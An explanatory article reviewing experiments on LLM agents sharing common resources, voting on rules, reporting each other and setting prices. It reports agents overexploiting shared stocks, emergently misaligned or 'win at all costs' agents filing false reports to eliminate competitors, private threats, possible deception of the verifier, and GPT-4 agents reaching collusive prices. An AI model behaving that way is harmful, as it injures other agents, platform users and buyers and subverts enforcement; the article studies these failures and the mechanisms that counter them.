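Five agents, all running on the same model, fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately and at the same time. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. The agents learn what the others caught and discuss it. Each earns $1,000 per ton and is instructed to optimise its own income over many months. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishing ends for good.

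Suppose each agent catches 10 tons in the first month. That leaves 50 tons, which double to 100, so they can catch the same amount next month. If one of them catches 30 tons instead, only 30 remain, which double to 60. The five can then catch no more than 30 tons a month between them, or 6 each, without shrinking the stock further.

All five agents have a reason to want a limit of 10 tons. A year under the limit brings each of them 120 tons, while emptying the lake in the first month brings each about 20. Whether an agent also has a reason to comply depends on how the others respond to a breach. If the others each keep catching 10 tons, an agent could take the remaining 60 at once and end the fishing, but it would gain from this only if its discount factor were below about 0.83. A small breach is more tempting. One extra ton leaves the lake 2 tons short the following month, and if all five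 share the cut, the agent that took it gains 1 ton and loses 0.4. If nobody cuts back, the shortfall grows until the lake is empty in the seventh month.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times each in the fishery and two equivalent scenarios, a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for all twelve months in 53 per cent of runs. The figure was 47 per cent for Claude 3 Opus, 40 for GPT-4-turbo, 20 for Qwen-110B and 7 for GPT-4. The other eight models in the main comparison, including Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-3.5, never kept the resource going for the full year and usually exhausted it in the first month. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the scores are dated, but the reasons for the failures are still of interest.

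Poor foresight was probably one reason the agents overused the resource. When the researchers added a sentence telling the agents how much each could take without shrinking the stock if all took the same amount, the resource lasted four months longer on average. The sentence did not change the payoffs, so the agents had the same reason to hold back without it. But it also gave them a figure to agree on, which may have helped them coordinate as well as plan. Discussion also helped. Without it, agents running on GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Qwen-110B overused the resource by 22 per cent.

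In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle on a sustainable catch before a newcomer joined them. The newcomer was told to maximise its own profit and be indifferent to the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53 to 33 per cent. In one run that went well, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then cut back after talking with the others. The others could not fine it in this version of the game, so their only possible threat was to overfish too, which would also have hurt them.

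### Half a kilowatt-hour of restraint

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) removed the discussion and tested newer models. Four agents play households that both produce and use electricity. Each has a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) by day, which it can store in its own battery or put into a shared reserve. At night it needs 10 kWh, which it can reduce by up to 3 kWh. It can request whatever its battery does not cover from the reserve, and it buys anything the reserve cannot supply from the grid at a high price. After using its own surplus, each agent is normally 2.75 kWh short, so the group is 11 kWh short.

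The researchers told each agent to keep its own supply running for as long as the run lasted. They warned it that heavy use would lower future capacity for everyone, including itself, but did not ask it to protect the reserve. The agents could not communicate or see what the others drew from the reserve, and they did not know that a run had 24 rounds.

The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts half full. If it contains *S* kWh, it regrows each day by

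*r* × *S* × (1 − *S*/60),

where *r* is a growth rate that the researchers set. Regrowth is fastest when the reserve is half full. At the lowest growth rate, 0.611, it is 9.17 kWh a day at that point, 5.1 kWh when only 10 kWh remain, and zero when the reserve is empty. If the agents draw 11 kWh every night, the reserve therefore shrinks slowly at first and then ever faster.

Very little restraint would have prevented this. At the lowest growth rate, the group needs 1.83 kWh a night more than the reserve can replace, or about half a kilowatt-hour per agent once wear on the reserve is included. Each agent could have switched off six times that amount. The researchers count a kilowatt-hour switched off as half as bad as one bought from the grid. By that measure, restraint is as bad for an agent as buying about 0.25 kWh a night, while an empty reserve is as bad as buying at least 1.4 kWh.

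To check that the reserve could last, the researchers computed the single policy a planner would choose for all four agents to maximise the group's electricity service. With a discount factor of 0.95, the planner never let the reserve fall below the level at which it regrows fastest. In a second computation with the same discount factor, agents that each maximised only their own service also preserved the reserve. A self-interested agent that was patient enough would therefore have had a reason to hold back, even without sanctions.

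The language models took too much from the reserve. At the lowest growth rate, each model had ten runs with low reasoning effort and ten with high effort. The shortfall in the table is how far the reserve was below the level at which it regrows fastest, averaged over the run.

| Model | Runs that emptied the reserve (low effort) | Average round when it emptied | Shortfall, low effort | Shortfall, high effort |
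|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10 of 10 | 19.8 | 39% | 46% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 9 of 10 | 17.0 | 46% | 10% |
| Grok-4.3 | 10 of 10 | 14.3 | 58% | 58% |

More reasoning helped Gemini-3.1-flash-lite a great deal, but the changes for the other two models could be due to chance. All three models preserved the reserve at growth rates high enough to replace the full 11 kWh. This is weak evidence of restraint, because agents that drew everything they needed every night would also have preserved it.

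Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say the agents behave like impatient optimisers. When the discount factor is 0.90 instead of 0.95, their calculated self-interested agents also drain the reserve, with an average shortfall of 58 per cent, almost exactly the same as Grok-4.3's. The researchers add that this match does not show that the model has an internal discount factor, since planning poorly, misunderstanding regrowth or failing to coordinate could produce the same pattern.

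A possible and even simpler explanation for Grok-4.3's requests is that the four agents just covered each night's demand without considering the future at all. Over the first twelve rounds, their combined requests averaged 1.11 times the fastest possible regrowth. Agents that stored their whole surplus, switched nothing off and requested the rest would have had the same average. If the Grok agents did ignore the future, they had a reason to comply but did not act on it.

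### From four agents to sixty-four

In a small group, an agent that takes too much soon notices the effect on its own share. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied what happens when groups grow. In each of the 20 rounds of one of their games, every agent takes either a restrained share of a common stock or twice that amount. If all of them hold back, the stock regrows completely after each round and each agent collects 2 units per round, 40 in total.

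Under the game's equations, the temptation to break the rule grows with group size. In a group of four where the other three always hold back, an agent that always takes double collects about 46 units, because it more than halves the stock over the 20 rounds. In a group of 64, the same agent collects about 79 units, because one agent hardly affects the stock. The gain from breaking the rule rises from 6 units to 39, although everyone still has a reason to want the rule.

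The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies in plain language and then turn them into code. The instructions for half of the strategies used a word such as "selfish" or "opportunistic", and the instructions for the other half used a word such as "altruistic" or "collective". A simulated population of 512 users then chose among the models and attitudes, and each user tended to copy others who earned more.

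In the common-stock game, welfare reached 91 per cent in groups of four and 15 per cent in groups of 64, on a scale from the worst possible total (zero) to the best (100 per cent). In the small groups, 44 per cent of users had a selfish assistant, compared with 81 per cent in the large ones. In a public goods game, where agents decide whether to pay into a common fund, welfare was 65 per cent in small groups and 4 per cent in large ones.

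Willis and colleagues think cooperation survived better in small groups because some happened to consist entirely of cooperative agents, whose high earnings led others to copy them. A group of 64 is almost never that uniform. The agents also saw only how many others had held back in the previous round, not who had broken the rule, so they could respond only by taking more themselves, which punishes everyone.

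### Punishing and rewarding by choice

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents punish individual offenders. Groups of seven play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, an agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot, which grows by 60 per cent before its members share it equally. If all seven share one pot, each token returns only 0.23 tokens to the agent that contributed it. An agent that keeps all 20 tokens while the others contribute therefore gains 15.4 tokens by not contributing. But if everyone contributes everything, each ends the round with 52 tokens, compared with 40 if nobody contributes.

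Before contributing, each agent chooses between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the group with sanctions can spend 1 token to take 3 from another member or to give it 1. If all six other members spend 1 token each to punish a free rider, the free rider loses 18 tokens, which is more than it gained by free-riding. If only five do, the free rider loses 15 and still comes out ahead. An agent whose token made the difference would get about 4.6 tokens back in the next round if the free rider then contributed in full, so even a self-interested agent could have a reason to punish.

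The table shows how the models behaved. A free rider is an agent that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Choices of the group with sanctions | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
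| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

People in the laboratory experiment that inspired this one contributed 18.3 tokens on average. Every reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering, contributed less than every other model. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning pushes models towards choices that are rational for the individual and bad for the group. However, the three versions of o3-mini contributed more as their reasoning effort increased, which complicates this conclusion.

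They did not end up richer, however. At high effort, o3-mini's contributions should have brought each agent about 47.5 tokens per round before sanctions, but they averaged 37, less than if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. Punishment accounts for the difference, since each punishment destroys 4 tokens, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target.

The most cooperative models used little punishment. Llama-3.3-70B gave about 17 reward tokens for every punishment token, and GPT-4o almost never punished, whereas people in the original experiment punished more than they rewarded. Fear of punishment therefore probably did not keep these models' contributions up. The researchers also deliberately gave the agents no goal, so Llama's generosity probably comes from its training. It does not show that a self-interested agent would contribute.

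### Rules that the agents write themselves

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the agents decide what they could do to each other, which the researchers had decided in all the experiments above. Five agents share the GovSim lake for up to twelve rounds. Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round and can save any surplus, but it drops out permanently if its catch and savings total less than 7 units.

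After each harvest, an agent can propose a law written as a short computer program. The law might cap catches, move savings between agents or remove a member from the group. A checker tests the program on a copy of the simulation, and the agents see a summary with a preview of its effects before they vote. A law that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round. By default, the system takes back anything an agent catches above a cap. Agents therefore gain nothing by breaking a cap, and the important question is whether they have a reason to vote for one.

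Rehm ran the experiment with three kinds of lake and eight models, two from each of four families: Claude (Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5), GPT-5.4 (Mini and Nano), Qwen 3.5 (Flash and 122B) and Mistral (Small 4 and Large 3). Each figure in the last two columns is the share of 40 runs, five per model, that lasted all twelve rounds with nobody starving.

| Lake | Sustainable catch per round | Need of five agents | Discussion only | Discussion and laws |
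|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| No slack | Falls to 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too small | Falls to 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

In the lake with no slack, the early rounds produce just enough surplus to cover the later shortage if the agents save it. In the smallest lake, fishing alone cannot feed all five agents.

The agents' own laws raised survival by 22.5 percentage points when the lake was abundant. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in 29 comparisons, but it is not statistically significant after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made. Almost half of the net gain came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which survived none of its five runs without the laws and four of five with them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano and both Qwen models also improved, Mistral Small 4 got worse, and the other two models stayed the same. There was no gain when the lake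 was scarce.

Agents at the smallest lake have little reason to comply with an ordinary quota. The lake can provide 28 units per round, which feeds four agents at 7 units each. If five agents share this equally, each gets 5.6 units, and all of them starve once their savings run out. An agent that takes 7 units anyway survives at least a little longer. The threat of losing later cooperation does not deter an agent that will starve if it complies. The agents also have no reason to want an equal quota, since it saves none of them.

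A rule that removed one agent would save the other four, so only those four would have a reason to want it. If the agents agreed on a lottery before anyone knew who would lose, each would have a four-in-five chance of survival, so all five could want that rule. The loser would have no reason to comply after the draw, but in this experiment the program would remove it automatically.

The voting only partly fits this reasoning. In the smallest lake, agents voted for a law in 6 per cent of cases when the preview named them as a victim, as one would expect of self-interested agents. But agents that such a law would have spared voted for it only 18 per cent of the time. Many of the laws were also poorly designed to win votes, since 91 of the 118 that named victims would have removed at least two members at once.

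In a separate test, Rehm took a law from one of the runs and varied when the removal would happen. The models approved it in 8 per cent of votes when it would remove a named agent at once, and in 55 per cent when the removal would come in a later round and the ballot named nobody. Telling the models truthfully who would later be removed lowered approval to 33 per cent. A removal that names nobody is like a lottery, in that each voter might be spared. The agents may also give less weight to later events, as those with the energy reserve seemed to.

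Extra resources can make a rule worth keeping again. Rehm gave 40 groups in the smallest lake a common treasury of 100 units. Five agents are 7 units short per round, so the treasury could cover the shortage for 14 rounds, longer than the game lasts. Eleven groups survived without starvation, ten of them with all five members. Qwen 3.5 Flash succeeded in all five of its runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 succeeded in three each. The other five models never did, although they could have voted to share out the treasury in the same way. Extended reasoning without a treasury also led to eleven successes, but all of them involved removing members. Reasoning therefore helped groups survive in this game, unlike in the public goods game.

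### What such tests reveal about motive

The condition of the lake does not show why the agents acted as they did. Agents that overfish may have planned badly rather than selfishly, and agents that hold back may not have seen restraint as the best way to serve themselves. Developers train language models to be helpful and considerate, which can make an agent hold back even where it would gain by taking more. As with an internalised quota, self-interested restraint can be distinguished from this trained restraint only when the agent knows it would gain by a breach. For example, an agent that learns that this is the fishery's last month gains nothing by leaving fish in the lake. If it still catches only 10 tons, something other than its own income must be holding it back.

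When agents in these experiments pursue their own interest, it is largely because they were prompted to. Results about selfish agents therefore depend partly on how each model interprets the prompt. In the public goods game of Willis and colleagues, groups made up entirely of "selfish" strategies from GPT-5.4 Mini did almost as badly as possible. Similar groups from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did well, because their "selfish" strategies cooperated far more often until the last round.

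Small changes in wording can also have larger effects than the stakes. In Rehm's tests with a fixed law and a lake that could not feed everyone, the models voted for their own removal 34 per cent of the time. Adding a sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91 per cent, and adding one about acting in their own interest lowered it to 2.5 per cent. An agent that can lose its self-interest after one sentence is a poor stand-in for one that wants resources or power regardless of its prompt. An agent with such lasting goals might exploit a weak rule more consistently, but it might also comply more reliably when compliance serves those goals, because a stray sentence would not distract it from them.

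Models may also recognise the game and repeat the lesson that everyone should hold back, without weighing their own payoffs. Hardin's pasture and the public goods game both appear with that lesson in many textbooks. Some indirect evidence suggests that the story matters. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite research in which language models changed their behaviour when the framing changed but the underlying game did not. In GovSim, models managed fish better than sheep or pollution, although the same equations govern all three. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because agents have to track only one quantity. Familiarity with overfishing could also explain the difference. Researchers could test whether recognition matters by giving agents the same payoffs in several unfamiliar stories that do not mention a lake, a pasture or a common fund.

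## Agents that can report each other

In GovSim, an agent that objects to another's catch can complain about it or overfish in return. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) gave language-model agents a stronger remedy by letting them report each other for breaking the rules. The platform may then ban the accused agent, and a banned agent earns nothing for the rest of the run.

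An agent gives up nothing when it reports another. In the public goods game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, by contrast, a punisher gave up a token of its own, and Alechina and colleagues had to pay monitors for their effort. Language models may favour an arrangement where somebody else does the punishing. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed and wrote their own rules in 30 runs, and never proposed that members pay to punish each other. They instead proposed deductions that the simulation or an overseer would administer. Reporting without a sacrifice solves the second-order problem, but it also means that an agent gives up nothing to make a false accusation.

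### Advertisers, chatbots and fishers

Ye and Steinhardt built three settings. In one, agents advertise products on a social media platform. Every round, 64 simulated users see all the posts, and each votes for a favourite or abstains. An agent's reward is the number of votes it gets. The nine rules are adapted from Meta's advertising policies and forbid things like deceptive claims and discriminatory targeting.

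In another setting, chatbots compete in pairs. Both answer the same request, five simulated users vote, and the winner gets one point. The eight rules come from OpenAI's policies. For example, they forbid helping with crimes and require answers to be useful and accurate.

The third setting, adapted from GovSim, is a lake that holds up to 3,000 fish. Each agent can catch up to 100 per round. If *P* fish remain after the catch, the stock grows by 0.3 × *P* × (1 − *P*/3000). Growth is highest, at 225 fish, when the lake is half full. If fewer than 100 fish remain, the fishing ends for good. The rules, adapted from a United Nations code for fisheries, call for sustainable catches and honest reporting but set no quota.

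There were 16 to 64 agents in the first two settings and 4 to 20 at the lake. Runs lasted 15 rounds, and half of the agents in each were meant to be non-compliant. Ye and Steinhardt made these agents in two ways, both starting from the model Qwen3-Next-80B:

- *Fine-tuning.* They trained the model further on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure computer code, which had nothing to do with advertising, fishing or reports. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave in unrelated tasks, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The compliant agents in these runs received the same amount of training on good advice and secure code.
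- *Prompting.* One prompt told agents to win at all costs but did not mention reports. A second added a hint that the enforcement system could eliminate competitors, and a third told them outright to use reports for this. The compliant agents received a prompt to be friendly, follow the rules and report violations.

After each run, another language model, GPT-5 mini, judged which agents had broken the rules. Despite instructions to follow the rules, the agents fine-tuned on bad data broke them far more often than the compliant agents in all three settings.

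### Reports as a weapon against competitors

At first, the platform banned every agent that anyone reported. Among the advertisers and the chatbots, the fine-tuned non-compliant agents filed many false reports, and the platform banned compliant agents nearly as fast as non-compliant ones.

Ye and Steinhardt measure this by comparing the shares of violators and compliant agents that the platform bans over a run. Random bans would score 1, and always banning violators at twice the rate of compliant agents would score 2. With fine-tuned agents, the platform scored 1.33 for the advertisers and 1.10 for the chatbots, but 3.14 for the fishers.

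An agent has hardly any reason to comply at a score of 1.10. Suppose the platform bans 30 per cent of compliant chatbots and, at that ratio, 33 per cent of violators. Breaking the rules then raises an agent's chance of a ban by 3 percentage points. To deter a violation, the agent's loss from a ban would have to be more than 33 times its gain from the violation.

Some agents wrote down why they filed false reports. One advertiser reported another for selling a similar product and added that "it's always good to eliminate competition". The agents fine-tuned on bad data reasoned like this far more often than the compliant ones. Agents trained on 20,000 bad examples also filed more false reports than agents trained on 10,000.

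Group size made no clear difference to how often advertisers made false reports, even though a false report gains them less in a larger group. If 16 advertisers share the 64 votes equally, each gets 4, and banning one raises the others to 4.27. With 64 advertisers, a ban raises the others only from 1 vote to 1.016, a gain about a seventeenth as large. An agent that weighs gains against losses would behave this way, because any gain justifies a report that carries no penalty. So would an agent that had not considered the size of the gain, and Ye and Steinhardt leave both explanations open.

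Language models also sometimes punish rule-keepers for no apparent benefit. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents playing a public goods game could pay to punish each other, and some models punished the most generous contributors. Revenge could explain this in people, but the models that did it most began in the first round, before anyone had punished them. The pattern also changed direction with model size and shifted with the wording of the instructions. False reports alone therefore do not prove a strategy, and the advertisers' written reasoning is better evidence.

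### Why the fishers mostly reported truthfully

The fine-tuned non-compliant fishers broke the rules too, but most of their reports were accurate. The same happened when Ye and Steinhardt repeated the experiment with a different model, GPT-OSS-120B. They attribute the contrast with the advertisers to which competitors can harm each agent. An advertiser can lose votes to any competitor, honest or not, so it benefits from removing either kind, while a fisher loses most to those who overfish.

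Suppose that ten fishers keep the lake half full, so that they can share 225 fish per round. If all ten hold back, each gets 22.5. A false report that gets one of them banned would raise the others to 25 each, a gain of 2.5. Now suppose that one of the ten takes 100 fish every round. The other nine must share the remaining 125, or 13.9 each, to keep the stock steady. A true report that gets the offender banned would raise them to 25 each, a gain of 11.1, which is more than four times the gain from a false report. For the 16 advertisers, a true report and a false one are each worth 0.27 votes, unless deceptive posts attract more votes than honest ones.

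Unlike the advertisers as a group, the fishers also have a reason to want their rule. Apart from abstentions, the advertisers share 64 votes whether all of them are honest or none are, so honesty cannot raise their average reward. It benefits the users instead. If eight fishers each request 100 fish per round, they empty the lake in the fifth round of fishing and get about 463 fish each. If they instead fish the stock down to half and then take only the regrowth, each gets about 550 fish over 14 rounds, and the lake is still half full.

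At the lake, compliant and non-compliant agents shared a motive to enforce the rule, because each wanted more fish and lost fish when another agent overfished. This motive gave no agent a reason to comply itself. A fisher can overfish and still gain by reporting others who do, so even agents that break the rule may be willing to enforce it. Whether such enforcers are honest depends on whether another agent's violation harms them more than its mere presence does. This is true at the lake but not in a contest for a fixed number of votes.

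Self-interest explains why the fishers reported agents that overfished, but not why they mostly left the rest alone. A false report would still have gained them 2.5 fish per round without any loss to themselves. If bans left only two fishers, each could take the maximum of 100 every round without exhausting the lake. An agent that cared only about its own catch would therefore have had a reason to report nearly everyone.

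Something else must have held the fine-tuned agents back. When a violation was easy to see, they may simply have followed the instruction to report it. Every fisher sees what the others caught in the previous round, whereas a chatbot sees only its last opponent's answer. Hiding the catches would show how much this visibility matters.

The share of violators is a less likely explanation for why the fishers' reports were much more reliable than the chatbots'. When most agents break the rules, even random reports are mostly accurate. But GPT-5 mini found violations by 55 per cent of the fishers in the sample that Ye and Steinhardt examined and by 56 per cent of the chatbots.

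### Agents told to win at all costs

At the lake, the agents that were only prompted to win filed false reports far more often than the fine-tuned agents. So many agents were gone within three rounds that the state of the fish stock hardly mattered. The platform scored 0.81, which means it banned compliant agents at a higher rate than violators.

Ye and Steinhardt think that these agents abused the system indiscriminately because of their instructions, whereas the fine-tuned agents adapted to each setting. It is not surprising that the prompted agents tried to eliminate their competitors. Although the prompt did not mention reports, it described the environment as a zero-sum contest, told the agents to ignore all ethical constraints, and said that their competitors would be eliminated.

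Their behaviour at the lake also fits self-interest better, since even a false report leaves more fish for the agent that files it. Agents with a general tendency to misbehave filed the truthful reports, while agents told to care only about reward filed none. This weakens the case that self-interest alone leads agents to report violations honestly, even when those violations hurt them.

The agents do not seem to have calculated carefully in the other settings either. Among the advertisers and chatbots, where an agent gains by removing any competitor, the same prompt increased false reports only modestly. The agents filed as many as the fine-tuned agents did only after they were given a hint about abusing reports. If they had weighed what each report would gain them, their false reports should not have been concentrated at the lake.

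### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compare five mechanisms. The simplest, which they call *Naive*, bans every agent that is reported. The other four use a small language model as a verifier. It reads the rules, the reporter's stated reason and the accused agent's visible actions over the last three rounds, and decides whether there was a violation.

In *Checked*, the platform bans the accused only if the verifier confirms the report. A false reporter loses nothing and can try again in the next round. If the verifier confirmed one false report in ten, a compliant agent reported once in each of 15 rounds would have a 79 per cent chance of a ban.

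In *Backfire*, the platform bans the reporter if the verifier rejects the report. This removes persistent liars quickly, but it also bans agents for honest mistakes. An honest agent whose reports fail one time in ten would have a 65 per cent chance of being banned within ten reports. Reporting then puts the reporter at risk, so the second-order problem returns.

*RepVote* gives each agent a reliability score instead. If the verifier has confirmed *v* of an agent's reports and rejected *f*, its score is

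(2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*).

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3, or 0.67. When one agent reports another, the reporting agent's score is added to the accused agent's suspicion total. Once that total reaches 0.67, the verifier examines the case. A single report from a new agent is therefore enough to trigger a check, but an unreliable agent must repeat the accusation or get support from others. After the check, the score of every agent that contributed a report goes up or down, and the total returns to zero.

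An agent can exploit this by mixing true reports with false ones. *EscRepVote* therefore makes each false report cost more than the last. The first counts as three rejected reports, the second as six and the third as nine, so the score becomes

(2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + *f*)).

The table shows one agent that files a true report, then a false one, and then two true reports for each further false one. It assumes that every report eventually reaches the verifier and that the verifier makes no mistakes.

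| Report | Score in RepVote | Score in EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1. True | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2. False | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 3. True | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4. True | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 5. False | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 6. True | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| 7. True | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 8. False | 0.64 | 0.27 |

After three false reports, the agent's score in RepVote is almost back where it began, and a little support from another agent is enough to trigger a check. In EscRepVote, it would take three reports from agents with such a low score to trigger one. To get back to 0.67 in EscRepVote, an agent needs six true reports in total after one false report, 18 after two, and 36 after three. In RepVote, two true reports make up for each false one. An agent that files 30 reports and wants to keep its score at 0.67 or above can therefore include ten false ones in RepVote but only two in EscRepVote.

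A flat triple penalty would be simpler, but an agent that alternated between true and false reports would then settle at a score of 0.25, and its further lies would not lower that score.

### Where each mechanism fails

The table shows how well each mechanism separated violators from compliant agents, on the scale where random bans score 1. Each figure is the average of eight repetitions.

| Setting and non-compliant agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
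|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Advertisers**, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Given a hint about reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| **Chatbots**, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Given a hint about reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
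| Told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| **Fishers**, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Given a hint about reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

Naive is worse than random in five of the twelve cases. Checked does well against agents told only to win at advertising or chatting, but poorly against agents that keep filing false reports. Backfire is the best mechanism against agents told to abuse reports, because those agents soon get themselves banned. But its score against fine-tuned chatbots, 0.72, is the worst result in the table.

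EscRepVote ranks first or second in eleven of the twelve cases. Ye and Steinhardt report that their best mechanism bans half as many compliant agents as Naive while catching the same share of violators. Among the advertisers told to win, EscRepVote and Backfire end up catching the same share of violators, but Backfire bans about twice as many compliant agents. EscRepVote also requires less work from the verifier than Checked in eight of the twelve cases. Its weakness is that it never bans an agent for making a false report. The platform has to wait for another agent to report the liar for breaking a rule, so it can be slow to remove violators.

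Small differences in the table mean little, because the same version of EscRepVote scored differently in a separate test with four repetitions instead of eight. For the fine-tuned advertisers, it scored 2.76 in the table and 3.40 in the separate test. For the chatbots told to win, it scored 3.93 in the table and 3.13 in the separate test. RepVote's lead among the fine-tuned fishers is larger. This lead could mean that escalating penalties do more harm than good where most reports are honest, but one result is not enough to show this.

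In principle, a reliability score could also change why agents report each other. An advertiser that wants its competitors removed would do best to find and report real violations, because a false report usually fails and makes the advertiser's next report less effective. Rivalry would then give self-interested agents a reason to enforce the rule honestly, even when violations do not hurt them.

The experiments do not test this, because the agents were told only that a report might get its target banned. They saw who had been banned but were not told directly whether the verifier had confirmed their reports. Agents therefore had little chance to learn that lying was a poor strategy, and EscRepVote worked mainly by filtering out bad reports. The scores in the table measure whom the platform bans, not whether the threat of a ban makes anyone comply.

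### The judge, the population and the length of the runs

All these results depend on GPT-5 mini's judgement of who broke the rules. Ye and Steinhardt compared it with a more expensive judge based on GPT-5.4, and the two agreed on 89 per cent of advertisers, 81 per cent of chatbots and 82 per cent of fishers. In most disagreements, only the GPT-5.4 judge found a violation. It found violations by 37 per cent of the fishers that GPT-5 mini had cleared, so some reports counted as false may have been true. Both judges read the agents' private reasoning, which other agents and the verifier could not see. A reporter could therefore miss a violation that existed only in an agent's plans.

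A determined agent could also try to deceive the verifier, for instance through the reason it gives for a report. Ye and Steinhardt did not test such attacks, but they found rare cases of agents using private messages to threaten competitors or to ask others to report someone.

The short runs favour EscRepVote, since its penalties never expire. Under its formula, the score of any agent that makes mistakes at a steady rate eventually falls towards zero, however low that rate is. An honest agent whose reports the verifier rejects one time in ten has a score of 0.67 after 20 reports, 0.36 after 100 and 0.22 after 200. The effect is small within 15 rounds, but a platform that ran for years would gradually come to ignore reports from its most active honest agents. Letting old penalties expire would prevent this, but a dishonest agent could then recover its score by waiting.

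Who gets banned also depends on the mix of agents. If a platform bans 20 per cent of compliant agents and 48 per cent of violators, an evenly split group of 100 loses 24 violators and 10 compliant agents. If only five were violators, the same rates would remove about two violators and 19 compliant agents. The rates would probably change, because fewer violators would file fewer false reports, but the experiments do not show how much they would change.

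They also don't include a group with no compliant agents, which would be the most direct test of whether self-interest can sustain enforcement. At the lake, noncompliant agents would still lose fish to each other's overfishing and could gain by reporting it. Among the advertisers, EscRepVote would have no honest reporters to rely on unless the agents learned that true reports work better against rivals than false ones.

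## When the agents' common interest is to break the rule

The advertisers in Ye and Steinhardt's experiment gained nothing, as a group, from rules that protected their platform's users. Sellers have even less reason to like a rule against cartels, because they all earn more, at the buyers' expense, if they all break it.

### Two sellers and their buyers

Suppose two AI agents, each working for one firm, decide every month how much of the same product to sell. Production costs nothing, and the price is 100 minus their total output. Economists call this Cournot competition. A firm that expects its rival to sell *q* units earns most by selling (100 − *q*)/2. Both firms do this only if each sells 33.3 units. The price is then 33.3, and each firm earns 1,111. A monopolist would sell 50 units at a price of 50 and earn 2,500, so if the two firms sold 25 units each, they would each earn 1,250.

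| | Other sells 25 | Other sells 33.3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Sell 25** | 1,250, 1,250 | 1,042, 1,389 |
| **Sell 33.3** | 1,389, 1,042 | 1,111, 1,111 |

For the firms, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If they met only once, the law would not need to do anything, because selling 33.3 units pays more whatever the rival does. Repeated dealings make the cartel possible, since the same threats can support good rules and bad ones. If a breach ends the cartel for good, it holds at a discount factor of about 0.53 or more. (A firm that cheats does best by selling 37.5 units, which earns it 1,406 once.)

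The cartel earns the two firms a combined 278 more per month. The buyers lose 972, measured as the difference between what the product is worth to them and what they pay for it.

To deter the cartel, a sanction has to outweigh the 139 that each firm gains per month. If an authority detects the cartel one month in four, it must take at least 556 from each firm each time. A smaller sanction is enough if the firms are less patient, because each is also tempted to cheat the other. At a discount factor of 0.9, an expected sanction of about 109 per month is enough to make a firm better off selling 37.5 units now and competing from then on, provided that the cheating firm escapes the sanction.

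Such a sanction gives the firms a common motive to comply, although neither has a reason to want the rule to exist. They also have no reason to enforce it while the cartel is profitable, so someone else has to.

### High prices without an agreement

AI sellers can reach high prices without instructions to do so. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds, with the task of maximising long-run profit. The agents could see each other's past prices but had no other way to communicate. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both of the prompts tested, each in 21 runs. Profits were close to a monopolist's when the prompt repeated the profit goal, and lower when it mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. The runs took place in December 2023 and January 2024, and a check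 with GPT-5.2 in February 2026 also produced prices above the competitive level.

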